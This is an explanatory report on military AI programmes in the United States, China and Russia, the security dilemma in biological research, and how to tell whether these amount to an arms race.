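The best-documented decision-support system is the American Maven Smart System, a map-based program that officers use for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an experiment in searching drone footage that analysts had no time to watch (Al-Monitor, 2026). Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir became the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes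 how the system works, based partly on unpublished Palantir documents.

Maven first gathers data. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Many of these came in incompatible formats, and analysts had sometimes carried printouts from one terminal to another. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

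Image-recognition software then searches the video and pictures and puts a yellow box around each possible target. Each detection carries a confidence score, according to the peace and conflict research website Vision of Humanity. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. Once people accept an object as a target, Maven lists aircraft or missiles that could hit it and ranks them by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. An officer approves the strike or passes the proposal to someone more senior. The user can then send the order and watch the result on the same screen.

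People can therefore intervene when they check the label, accept the target, choose the weapon and approve the strike, and sometimes afterwards if they can recall the aircraft. The crew of a jammed drone has far fewer opportunities to intervene. How useful these opportunities are depends on whether people have time to think and a source of information other than Maven. Outdated intelligence, which press reports blame for the American strike on a school in Minab, can pass through every approval if each officer is looking at the same map.

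Language models, a later addition, let analysts question the data in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published the measurements behind those figures.

Maven used Anthropic's Claude model during the Iran war. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS reports that Anthropic is challenging the designation in court. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have agreed to supply models for classified networks.

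### Maven in the Iran war

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, gave a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days. These figures imply just over 300 a day after the first day, so the higher opening rate probably owed much to targets planners had prepared in advance.

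Officials have given different accounts of Maven's part in choosing the targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on it to identify the most important ones. But in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that a specialist group drew up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI then helped decide when to strike (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Both accounts could be true if analysts had listed bases and headquarters before the war while Maven found missile launchers and other mobile targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said that people always made the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. His statement is compatible with either account, since people can approve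 targets that software proposed.

The evidence that Maven saves labour is strong. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting team of about 20 in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed as well as a team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, partly because of the war.

There is much less evidence that Maven makes strikes more accurate. CSIS writes that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the results CSIS cites measure speed and staff numbers. *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when American forces introduced AI into targeting there, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. This does not prove that AI caused the increase, because the number and type of strikes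 may also have changed.

The pace of the strikes did not win the war either. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Stanley concluded that the Pentagon had underestimated how long wars last and had to prepare its supply chains for fights of 90 or 180 days.

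### American drones and GenAI.mil

The United States has adopted cheap drones more slowly than targeting software. Its forces have the Switchblade and, since December 2025, LUCAS, a long-range attack drone that costs about $35,000. In 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told the services to treat small drones more like ammunition than like aircraft, and the Pentagon announced plans to buy hundreds of thousands of them. But according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon was still struggling with serious technical and organisational bottlenecks in September 2026.

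The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a single headquarters for the armed forces' scattered drone programmes, with some of the powers of a separate service. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin work. The Pentagon wants Congress to pass a law for it, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

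Office AI has spread much faster. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website where its staff can use commercial language models. It started with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*. Michael said in June that the number of AI users had risen from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million "using AI every day".

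The claim that 1.5 million people used GenAI.mil "every day" in June is almost certainly wrong. That same month the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, said that just over 1.6 million people "have used" it. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September James Mazol, another senior official, gave a figure of 1.7 million, of whom about 500,000 used it nearly every day. The June figure of 1.5 million therefore probably counts everyone who had tried the site at least once. Mazol also dated the figure of 80,000 to January 2025, the start of Trump's second term, rather than to December. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a weekly figure higher than Mazol's total. The safest estimate is half a million regular users, about one in six of the department's staff.

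Staff use it mostly for mundane work. Michael's examples were writing job descriptions and drafting a report to Congress in 5 hours instead of 200. Staff have also made more than 100,000 agents for particular tasks. Fortune (2026) noted it was still unclear whether the work was any good. Mazol said the strongest models would also go on to the secret and top-secret networks. There they could summarise intelligence for operational planners, and an error would matter much more.

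### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese strategists describe military modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave armed forces tanks, ships and aircraft, and "informatisation" connected them through sensors and networks. In the next stage, "intelligentized" warfare, AI would help to find targets, advise commanders and control large numbers of uncrewed weapons. China's defence white paper of July 2019 described this stage as approaching, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called at the Communist Party's congress for faster work on uncrewed, intelligent forces. In this theory, the side that understands the battle and decides faster can paralyse the other side's whole system without destroying its forces one by one.

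China also has its own reasons to want such tools. Its army last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam, and its military press has complained for years of officers who cannot judge a situation or make decisions. Software that proposes a plan appears to address this weakness, but inexperienced officers are also less able to notice when the plan is wrong.

At a parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, China showed uncrewed jets designed to fly with crewed fighters, very large underwater drones, uncrewed boats and four-legged robots that Chinese media call "wolves". Officials had said beforehand that all the equipment in the parade was in active service. Most of the robots crossed Tiananmen Square on trucks, and the parade did not show how many of them China has or whether they can find targets without help. China does operate and export large armed drones that crews fly remotely.

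Procurement notices are better evidence of what the army is buying. In notices from 2023 and 2024, researchers at Georgetown University found nearly 2,900 AI-related contract awards to more than 1,500 organisations. Many of the repeat winners were young private companies and universities rather than the state conglomerates whose poor quality Raska described. This suggests that military-civil fusion has made some progress since his 2020 account. However, the notices omit the most secret work, and a contract award is not evidence that the product performs well.

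Some of this work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Llama, from the American company Meta, into ChatBIT, a tool for military questions. In 2025 Reuters found a series of army tenders that mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese open model. The state arms maker Norinco also presented a self-driving military vehicle that year that used DeepSeek. None of this shows that DeepSeek guides weapons in service. Open models suit a secretive buyer because they run on closed networks and their developer cannot withdraw them in the way that Anthropic might have withdrawn Claude.

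### Russia's drones and the parts inside them

Russia has less AI than the United States or China, but in recent years it has had far more experience of large-scale drone warfare than China. Its forces use very large numbers of remotely piloted quadcopters, along with the Lancet, which crews steer into guns and vehicles, and the Geran-2, a long-range drone of Iranian design. The basic Geran-2 flies to coordinates that its crew enters before launch, so it needs no AI. In 2025 Ukrainian specialists found some Geran-2s with cameras and small computers that could process images in flight. By then they had also recovered V2U drones, but far fewer of them than ordinary drones.

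Russia has also created new military organisations for drones. In August 2024 the defence ministry set up Rubikon, a centre that tests drones, trains crews and sends its own units to the front. In November 2025 a Russian commander announced that the Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, had been formed. Ukraine had created a branch with the same name in 2024.

The computers in Russia's smarter drones are mostly foreign. The V2U carried a Chinese minicomputer built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a module meant for factory robots and cameras. Sanctions prohibit its sale to Russia, but middlemen in other countries can buy modules and send them on. Chinese factories also supply many of the motors, batteries and optical fibre.

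Export controls are much weaker against drones than against the training of large AI systems. Training takes many thousands of advanced chips, while a drone needs one small module that shops around the world sell to hobbyists. Russia's dependence on imported modules still limits it, because it cannot easily make substitutes and China could reduce the supply.

| | In service or combat use | On trial, in development or on show | Announced |
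|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Maven, GenAI.mil, Switchblade, LUCAS | Project Whiplash, an attempt to build autonomous armed jet skis | Autonomous Warfare Command, purchases of hundreds of thousands of small drones |
| China | Large armed drones with remote crews | Robot "wolves" and uncrewed jets from the 2025 parade, Norinco's DeepSeek vehicle | An "intelligentized" force |
| Russia | Piloted and fibre-optic drones, Lancet, Geran-2, some V2Us | Geran-2s with onboard image processing | Further growth of the Unmanned Systems Forces |

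### What prompted these programmes

The American LUCAS drone is a clear case of one state's weapon prompting another's. Iran developed the Shahed-136, a slow, cheap drone that can fly well over 1,000 kilometres. Russia bought it in 2022, used it against Ukrainian cities and power stations, and then built its own version, the Geran-2. American engineers studied a captured Shahed and designed LUCAS to be similar. The United States stationed its first LUCAS unit in the Middle East and used the drones against Iran in 2026. Russia and the United States both copied an Iranian design, so rivalry among the three great powers only partly explains why these drones spread.

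An earlier American programme, Replicator, was explicitly a response to China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it in August 2023 as a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. She said it would help to overcome China's main advantage, its greater numbers of ships, missiles and people. American industry could not yet meet this target, and the armed forces had received only hundreds of systems when the two years ended.

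Both armies in Ukraine jammed each other's radio links, so they needed drones with onboard guidance that could finish an attack without one. A former Pentagon official who worked in the office that revised the American rules on autonomous weapons wrote in War on the Rocks, an American defence journal, that jamming in the war had shown AI-enabled weapons to be necessary. Jamming would have created this need even if neither side had any AI. Hegseth likewise justified the Autonomous Warfare Command by citing the lessons of Ukraine, above all the need to adapt quickly, rather than any particular Chinese or Russian weapon.

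Michael attributed GenAI.mil's rapid growth to staff already using such tools at home, and described the Pentagon as trying to catch up with what was "basic in the commercial world". He brought up China when discussing data centres, because he feared that local opposition would hold back construction in America while China built wherever it liked. Stanley also used the language of rivalry in September, when he responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

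## Genetic engineering, and why defensive research can look like a weapons programme

A laboratory that studies plague could be developing a vaccine, a weapon or both, whereas an attack drone is clearly military. Because the purpose of such research is hard to tell from outside, genetic engineering is a good test of whether states can frighten one another into an arms race that none of them wants.

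Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, wrote that many of the ways a state makes itself safer "decrease the security of others". Bars on the windows of a house threaten only burglars, but states seldom have such a harmless option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and Germany knew that the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Even two states that are content with the status quo can arm against each other, because each mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

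### Jervis's two variables

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether outsiders can tell the two apart.

One measure of the advantage is cost. Suppose a state spends $100 million on new weapons and its rival can cancel the threat with $50 million of defences. If the first state answers with $25 million and each later response is also half the size of the one before, their combined spending never passes $200 million. If each response has to be a fifth larger than the last, spending grows without limit. The advantage also determines whether a state gains by striking first, which matters most in a crisis.

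Outsiders can sometimes judge a state's intentions from what it builds. A fortress cannot cross a border, so a neighbour with no plans to attack has little reason to respond to one. But aggressors want protection too. Hitler built a line of forts, and in 1936 his foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to change their policies once France could no longer enter Germany.

Jervis combined the two variables into four cases:

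| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | The most dangerous case: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and are tempted to strike first | The dilemma exists, but states can often feel safe without alarming others much |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; other states get some warning | The safest case |

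### Why biology is the hard case

Scientists who develop vaccines have to handle dangerous microbes safely, understand how they cause disease and test treatments against them. Anyone developing a biological weapon needs most of the same skills and much of the same equipment. Even a finished vaccine could serve defence or attack, because an army that planned to spread a disease would want to protect its own soldiers first.

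Threat assessment, the study of what an enemy might be able to do, is even harder to tell from weapons work. Jervis noticed the same difficulty with submarines. A state may study how to hunt them only to learn whether its own are safe, but its rival sees it learning to hunt submarines. In biology, the most convincing way to find out whether a weapon would work is to make something like it. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly done such work. In one project, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without any live agent in it. American officials called the work defensive, while some arms-control specialists thought it broke the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States would probably have judged Russia or China much more harshly for doing the same.

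The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity cannot be justified by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment for spreading them in war or for other hostile purposes. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden microbes or experiments, it covers microbes that nobody could have made in 1972. This also makes it hard to enforce, since visitors to a laboratory can see its equipment but not what its owners intend.

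In any case, the convention provides for no such visits. Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still has no independent inspection body. Its members agreed in the 1980s to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, but many do not send them, and nobody checks those that arrive. From 1995 diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and visits. The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The *New York Times* published its story about those laboratories six weeks later. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work.

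The advantage of attack is less clear in biology. An attacker can choose the disease and the moment, while a defender has to prepare for many diseases and may need months to produce a new vaccine. But germs act slowly, their effects depend on the weather, and they may spread back to the attacker's own people. A nuclear power also has little need for biological weapons as a deterrent, which was one reason President Nixon gave up the American ones in 1969. Some defences, such as masks, air filters and systems for spotting outbreaks early, are easy to recognise as defences and threaten no one, so a government that wants to reassure its rivals can fund those first.

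### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and, with Britain and the United States, was one of the three governments that kept its official text. Within about two years of signing it, Soviet leaders ordered a large secret expansion of their biological weapons programme. They hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists used the new methods of genetic engineering to try to make disease agents more effective. An anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspicious. A senior scientist from the programme defected in 1989 and described it, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

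Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. American intelligence may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that double agents had fed Moscow false reports of a secret American programme.

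Alibek's account is good evidence that the security dilemma applies to biology, because Soviet officials thought the remaining American laboratories, which worked on defence, were a cover for a weapons programme. But fear explains only part of the Soviet Union's conduct. The United States had no growing arsenal for it to match, and a government that only feared cheating could have asked for inspections, which Soviet negotiators generally resisted.

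Soviet scientists also promoted the programme because military rivalry gave them an argument for research they already wanted to do. Under Stalin, the state had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an influential biochemist, obtained money for molecular biology partly by promising the leadership that it would produce new weapons.

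Jervis came to doubt how much the security dilemma explained. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls being surprised to realise that Jervis did not think it had caused the Cold War. The dilemma assumes that both sides would be satisfied if they felt safe. If they also disagree about who should govern Europe or Taiwan, much of the conflict will remain even if they reassure each other about their laboratories.

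British and American experts visited some of the former Biopreparat sites under a 1992 agreement. The agreement broke down within a few years, and the experts never gained access to the Russian defence ministry's main laboratories. Outsiders therefore know far more about Biopreparat, the programme's civilian cover, than about what happened to its main military laboratories.

### Insect Allies

A later US programme alarmed foreign scientists, although it was never secret. In November 2016 DARPA announced research on protecting crops already growing in the fields. Breeders and genetic engineers normally change a plant's seeds, so farmers whose crops meet a drought or a new disease have to wait for the next season. *Insect Allies*, DARPA's page on the programme, describes a faster approach, in which insects would carry modified viruses to the plants and the viruses would change the plants' traits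 within a single season. The programme was openly about defence as well as farming, because the page lists natural threats such as drought and frost but "especially" threats that "state or non-state actors" might introduce.

In October 2018, a group of biologists and lawyers argued in *Science* that the research seemed unlikely to do much for American agriculture or to help in an emergency (Reeves, Voeneky et al., 2018, *Agricultural research, or a new bioweapon system?*). They warned that other countries might therefore suspect that the programme's real aim was to make biological weapons and a way to deliver them, which would breach the convention.

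The choice of insects was central to the argument. The critics asked why DARPA did not use spraying equipment, which gives farmers more control over where a treatment goes. Silja Voeneky, a professor of international law, called the use of insects to spread disease "a classical bioweapon" in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Pentagon bugs study stirs bioweapon fears*. According to the Max Planck Society's *A step towards biological warfare with insects?* (2018), Guy Reeves, the lead author, also thought the technique would be easier to use to harm crops than to improve them.

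The critics did not claim to know DARPA's motives. Derek Caetano-Anollés, another of the authors, told Olena, in *Questions Raised About DARPA-Funded Crop Program*, that they were not accusing the agency of making a weapon. They worried mainly that the programme could look like a weapons programme to other countries, which might then start their own, as in Jervis's dilemma. The Max Planck Society, whose institute employed some of the authors, added that this could happen whether or not the research succeeded.

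DARPA rejected the criticism. Blake Bextine, who managed the programme, told Gizmodo that "DARPA is not producing biological weapons". He accepted that the technology could be dual use, and said this was why DARPA had given the work to universities, kept it transparent and involved regulators and ethicists. The researchers were free to publish their results. A DARPA spokesperson complained that the critics had never contacted the agency and said their article was "peppered with inaccuracies". For example, it counted three research teams when there were four. DARPA said it chose insects because farmers did not have the infrastructure to spray such viruses. All the work took place in closed facilities, and DARPA planned to use short-lived insects and make temporary changes that plants would not pass on to their seeds.

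Openness was DARPA's best defence, since a government that wanted a secret weapon would be unlikely to give the work to academics who could publish it. But openness does not stop others from misusing the published results. DARPA's answer about the insects was weaker. Jason Delborne, a specialist in the social effects of genetic engineering at North Carolina State University, found the critics persuasive about the insects because American farms already have well-established spraying equipment.

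The programme has since ended. Critics had feared that other states would respond by starting weapons programmes. There is no public evidence that any did, though a state that did so would have tried to hide it. The four contracts were worth about $27 million in all, so even a small defensive programme can worry people abroad.

### American findings on Russia and China

The State Department reports each year on whether other countries keep their arms-control agreements. In 2021 it judged that Russia "maintains an offensive BW [biological weapons] program" and is violating the convention, and it repeated this in later reports. A measure in the U.S. Congress quotes the 2021 judgement. Russia denies the accusation and says its military laboratories work only on defence.

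The department was more cautious about China. The Washington Times (2022) reported that the department believed China had carried out offensive work until 1987, three years after joining the convention, and had never fully disclosed it. On China's current work, the department wrote only that activities "with dual-use applications" raised concerns. Chinese officials had refused for the second year in a row to meet American officials about the matter.

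The State Department's *2025 Arms Control Treaty Compliance Report* (2025) again has entries on both countries. According to The Washington Times (2025), the department found that China's military continued research on biology and toxins "with potential military applications" in 2024 and was using AI in this work. China maintains that it has never had a biological weapons programme.

The finding against Russia is much more serious than the one against China. The department accuses Russia of having a weapons programme but accuses China, for recent years, of doing research that could be useful in one. The same could be said of almost any military medical laboratory, including American ones. China's refusal to discuss this research is a better reason for suspicion than the research itself.

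Outsiders have little means of checking either finding. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, criticised an earlier edition of the compliance report for offering little evidence. The department may have sources it cannot reveal, but other governments then have to decide how far to trust Washington.

Americans who suspect that China's research goes beyond defence often cite its military writers. In 2010 Guo Jiwei, a professor at a Chinese military medical university, published the book *War for Biological Dominance*. In 2015 He Fuchu, then head of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, predicted that biotechnology would become a new "commanding height" of national defence. The 2017 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's National Defence University, treats biology as a domain of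 military struggle and mentions the possibility of attacks on the genes of particular ethnic groups.

These books and articles show that senior Chinese officers take biology seriously as a part of future war, but not that anyone has ordered a weapon. Officers write about what an enemy might do as well as what they want to do themselves, and a military doctor who argues that biology is decisive is also arguing for a larger budget. American strategists have written in similar terms. McCreight, for example, predicted devices that enter the brain. Ethnic weapons also face a scientific obstacle, because human populations overlap too much genetically to be cleanly separated.

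### Russia's accusations and the American release of June 2026

Russia has made the most public accusations. Around the time the *Science* article on Insect Allies appeared, Russian officials said the United States was running a secret weapons programme at a laboratory in Georgia. The War Zone's *DARPA's Virus-Carrying Bugs Aren't Officially Weapons* called the allegation "entirely unsupported". When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it made similar claims about laboratories there.

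The United States did fund these laboratories. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it paid for a programme to secure former Soviet weapons sites. The programme later grew to help neighbouring countries store dangerous microbes safely and detect outbreaks. The Pentagon said in 2022 that it had supported 46 laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites in Ukraine over two decades. Russia used this support to accuse the United States of weapons work of its own.

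The convention allows a member to take a complaint to the UN Security Council, and in 2022 Russia became the first to do so. It asked the council to set up a commission to investigate the Ukrainian laboratories. On 2 November, only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The complaint therefore led to no investigation, and a complaint against Russia would be even less likely to lead to one, because Russia can veto the council's decisions.

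On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing US director of national intelligence, lent unexpected support to the accusations by announcing what her office called new evidence of American funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026) also cites an earlier intelligence warning that one Ukrainian laboratory probably held dangerous pathogens and that Russia might attack or seize it. The warning concerns safety in wartime and does not imply that the laboratory was making weapons.

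In *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, Raymond (2026) checked the declassified material that came with the announcement. He found no reference to 120 laboratories, American funding or "gain-of-function" research, which alters organisms or viruses to study what mutations might do. The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) wrote that Gabbard was echoing Russian disinformation. Reason's *Tulsi Gabbard's not-so-shocking revelation of U.S.-funded veterinary biolabs in Ukraine* (2026) objected that the information was neither new nor alarming.

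Russia took it up within a week. According to Russian state broadcaster RT's *МО России* (2026), Lieutenant General Aleksei Rtishchev said on 19 June that the American data confirmed Ukraine's violation of the convention. Rtishchev commands Russia's nuclear, chemical and biological defence troops.

Jervis's theory assumes that governments sincerely fear each other, but nobody outside the Kremlin can be sure that Russia's fear is sincere. Russian leaders may believe what they say about the laboratories, as Alibek once believed in a hidden American programme. They may also have wanted a justification for the invasion. Either way, they benefit because nobody has the recognised authority to inspect a laboratory and declare the charge false.

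Russia's own laboratories raise similar doubts. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026) reports that Russian officials gave conflicting accounts of an employee's death at a plague research institute. The death is not evidence of weapons work, and such institutes serve public health because wild animals in parts of Russia still carry plague. But the Soviet Union also used its anti-plague institutes for military research, so foreign governments have reason to be wary when official accounts conflict.

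### The American biotechnology commission

The most explicit American call for a race in biology came from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB). The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) describes it as an independent commission in the legislative branch, so it advises Congress and does not set policy. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (April 2025), the commissioners wrote that the United States was falling behind China in key areas and had three years to respond. They asked the government to spend at least $15 billion over five years, and summed up their strategy as "make America innovate faster, and slow China down".

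The commissioners wrote that they had "every reason to believe" that the Chinese Communist Party would weaponise biotechnology, but most of their evidence concerns trade. They open with an imaginary crisis over Taiwan in which China stops exporting a cancer drug. They cite an industry survey in which 79 per cent of American biopharmaceutical companies depended on Chinese firms for at least part of their manufacturing, and they point out that in 2024 China cut off exports of two metals used in chips. This makes a strong case that China could use medicines as leverage, but it is much weaker evidence that China plans to use disease as a weapon.

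Much in the same document could worry Chinese officials. The commissioners want the Pentagon to "field biotechnology at scale across the force" and want Congress to keep American biological data from China. They also recommend working with China "where prudent" on safety standards, but Chinese officials may well pay more attention to the promise to slow China down. China's draft export controls of October 2026, which include five biomedical technologies, would restrict the flow of knowledge out of China.

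Congress has acted on part of the advice. Its defence bill of December 2025 included a version of the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal agencies and their contractors from using certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. But BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025) notes that, after the commissioners had finished their work, the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding for universities and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the agency that approves new drugs. These cuts suggest that the government did not put the race with China above everything else.

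### Enhanced soldiers and brain-computer interfaces

The commissioners also warned of "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers with fused human and artificial intelligence" (the PLA is the Chinese army). They connected this with a Chinese strategy of "intelligent warfare", but Chinese strategists mainly use that term for AI and uncrewed weapons. Their other example was He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that babies had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. He said he wanted to make the children resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and nobody has shown that the army was involved in the experiment.

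John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, made the more specific claim in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2020 that China had conducted tests on its own soldiers in the hope of giving them "biologically enhanced capabilities". He published no evidence, and the Chinese foreign ministry dismissed his article as lies. A year later the Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry", without explaining what that weaponry was. In October 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, warned a youth festival that scientists might one day create soldiers who felt no fear or pain, and that this could be worse than a nuclear bomb. He did not announce a programme to create such soldiers.

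The documented research is much more modest. In 2023 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese military scientists had put a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny and very hardy animal, into human stem cells, which made the cells more resistant to radiation. The team suggested that the work might one day help soldiers survive nuclear fallout. This was military research on enhancement, but it was done only on cells in a laboratory.

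Genetically enhanced soldiers would also take a long time to produce, because a child born from an embryo edited in 2026 could not join an army until about 2045. Endurance, intelligence and courage depend on many genes as well as on upbringing and training, and nobody knows how to raise them reliably by editing a few genes. Doctors can now edit the cells of adults to treat some inherited diseases, but the treatment is demanding and corrects a known fault, which is easier than improving a healthy person. Armed forces already have simpler means of enhancement, such as the stimulants American pilots have taken to stay awake on long missions.

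Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for a machine, have advanced further. In 2015 DARPA revealed that a paralysed woman, who had electrodes implanted in her brain as part of a project on artificial limbs, had flown a simulated F-35 fighter. In 2019 the agency paid six teams to develop interfaces that healthy soldiers could use without surgery, perhaps to control drones. Chinese researchers have also implanted devices in paralysed patients. None of the three armed forces is known to have issued a brain-computer interface to its troops. A hand controller is still faster and more reliable for most tasks, and some drones increasingly steer themselves.

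## Whether this is an arms race

An arms race is an abnormally fast build-up of weapons by rival states, each of which arms largely in response to the other. Armed forces also regularly replace old weapons with better ones whatever their rivals do, and this alone is not an arms race. If American and Chinese programmes are largely responses to each other, restraint by one government might slow both, but it would change little in the other country if each would buy the same drones and software anyway.

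### How to recognise an arms race

To identify an arms race, scholars generally look for rivalry between the states, abnormal growth in their weapons or military spending, and signs that each is reacting to the other. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a strict definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace required that the rivals be roughly comparable in strength and that the growth come from their competition rather than from domestic pressures. He put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none.

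The naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War is the usual example of an arms race. Each government watched the other's shipyards and ordered battleships in response, and both could count how many were built.

Growth in military spending is fairly easy to check when governments publish honest budgets. It is harder to show that one state is reacting to another, because two budgets can rise together for other reasons, such as growth in both economies or fear of a third state. A programme is better evidence of a reaction if one government started it soon after a change in the other's forces and documents explain the decision.

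### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who had driven ambulances in the First World War, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. For two equal states, it takes this form:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

x and y are the two states' levels of armament, and the left side of each equation is how fast that level changes. The coefficient k measures how strongly a state reacts to its rival's arms, and the coefficient a measures how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The term g stands for grievances, which would make a state arm even if its rival had no arms.

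Suppose, for illustration, that a = 1, k = 0.6 and g = 1. Two unarmed states start to arm because of their grievances, and then each reacts to the other. The build-up stops when the pressure to arm equals the burden. This happens when 0.6x + 1 = x, so x = 2.5 for each state. If neither reacted to the other, both would stop at 1. Mutual fear therefore raises each state's arms to 2.5 times that level, but not without limit.

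If a third identical state joins and each state reacts to both of the others, the buildup no longer levels off. Each extra unit of arms that all three acquire adds 1.2 units (2k) to the pressure on each of them but only 1 unit (a) to the burden. After ten units of time, two states would have about 2.5 units of arms each, while three would have about 32 each and their buildup would still be accelerating.

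This result should not be applied directly to the United States, China and Russia, because it assumes that all three fear one another, and China and Russia are currently partners. If China and Russia ignore each other's arms, while each reacts to the United States and the United States reacts to both, arms levels settle again under the same numbers. They settle at about 7.9 for the United States, which has two rivals, and 5.7 for each of the others, which have one. Whether three powers can reach a stable level of arms therefore depends partly on how far the two weaker ones trust each other.

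The states in Richardson's model also react mechanically, so they cannot bargain, look ahead or decide that a rival's new weapon is useless. Political scientists who fitted similar equations to Cold War military budgets often found that a state's budget from the previous year predicted its next one better than its rival's spending did. Armed forces and their suppliers tend to defend their existing budgets, which can look like an arms race from outside.

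### Those who say the race must be won

American defence officials have used the term "arms race" for years to argue for more money. In 2018 Michael Griffin, then a senior Pentagon official, said that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it", and called for more investment. Two years later Will Roper, who ran the Air Force's purchasing, warned against falling behind in a "digital arms race with China". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI.

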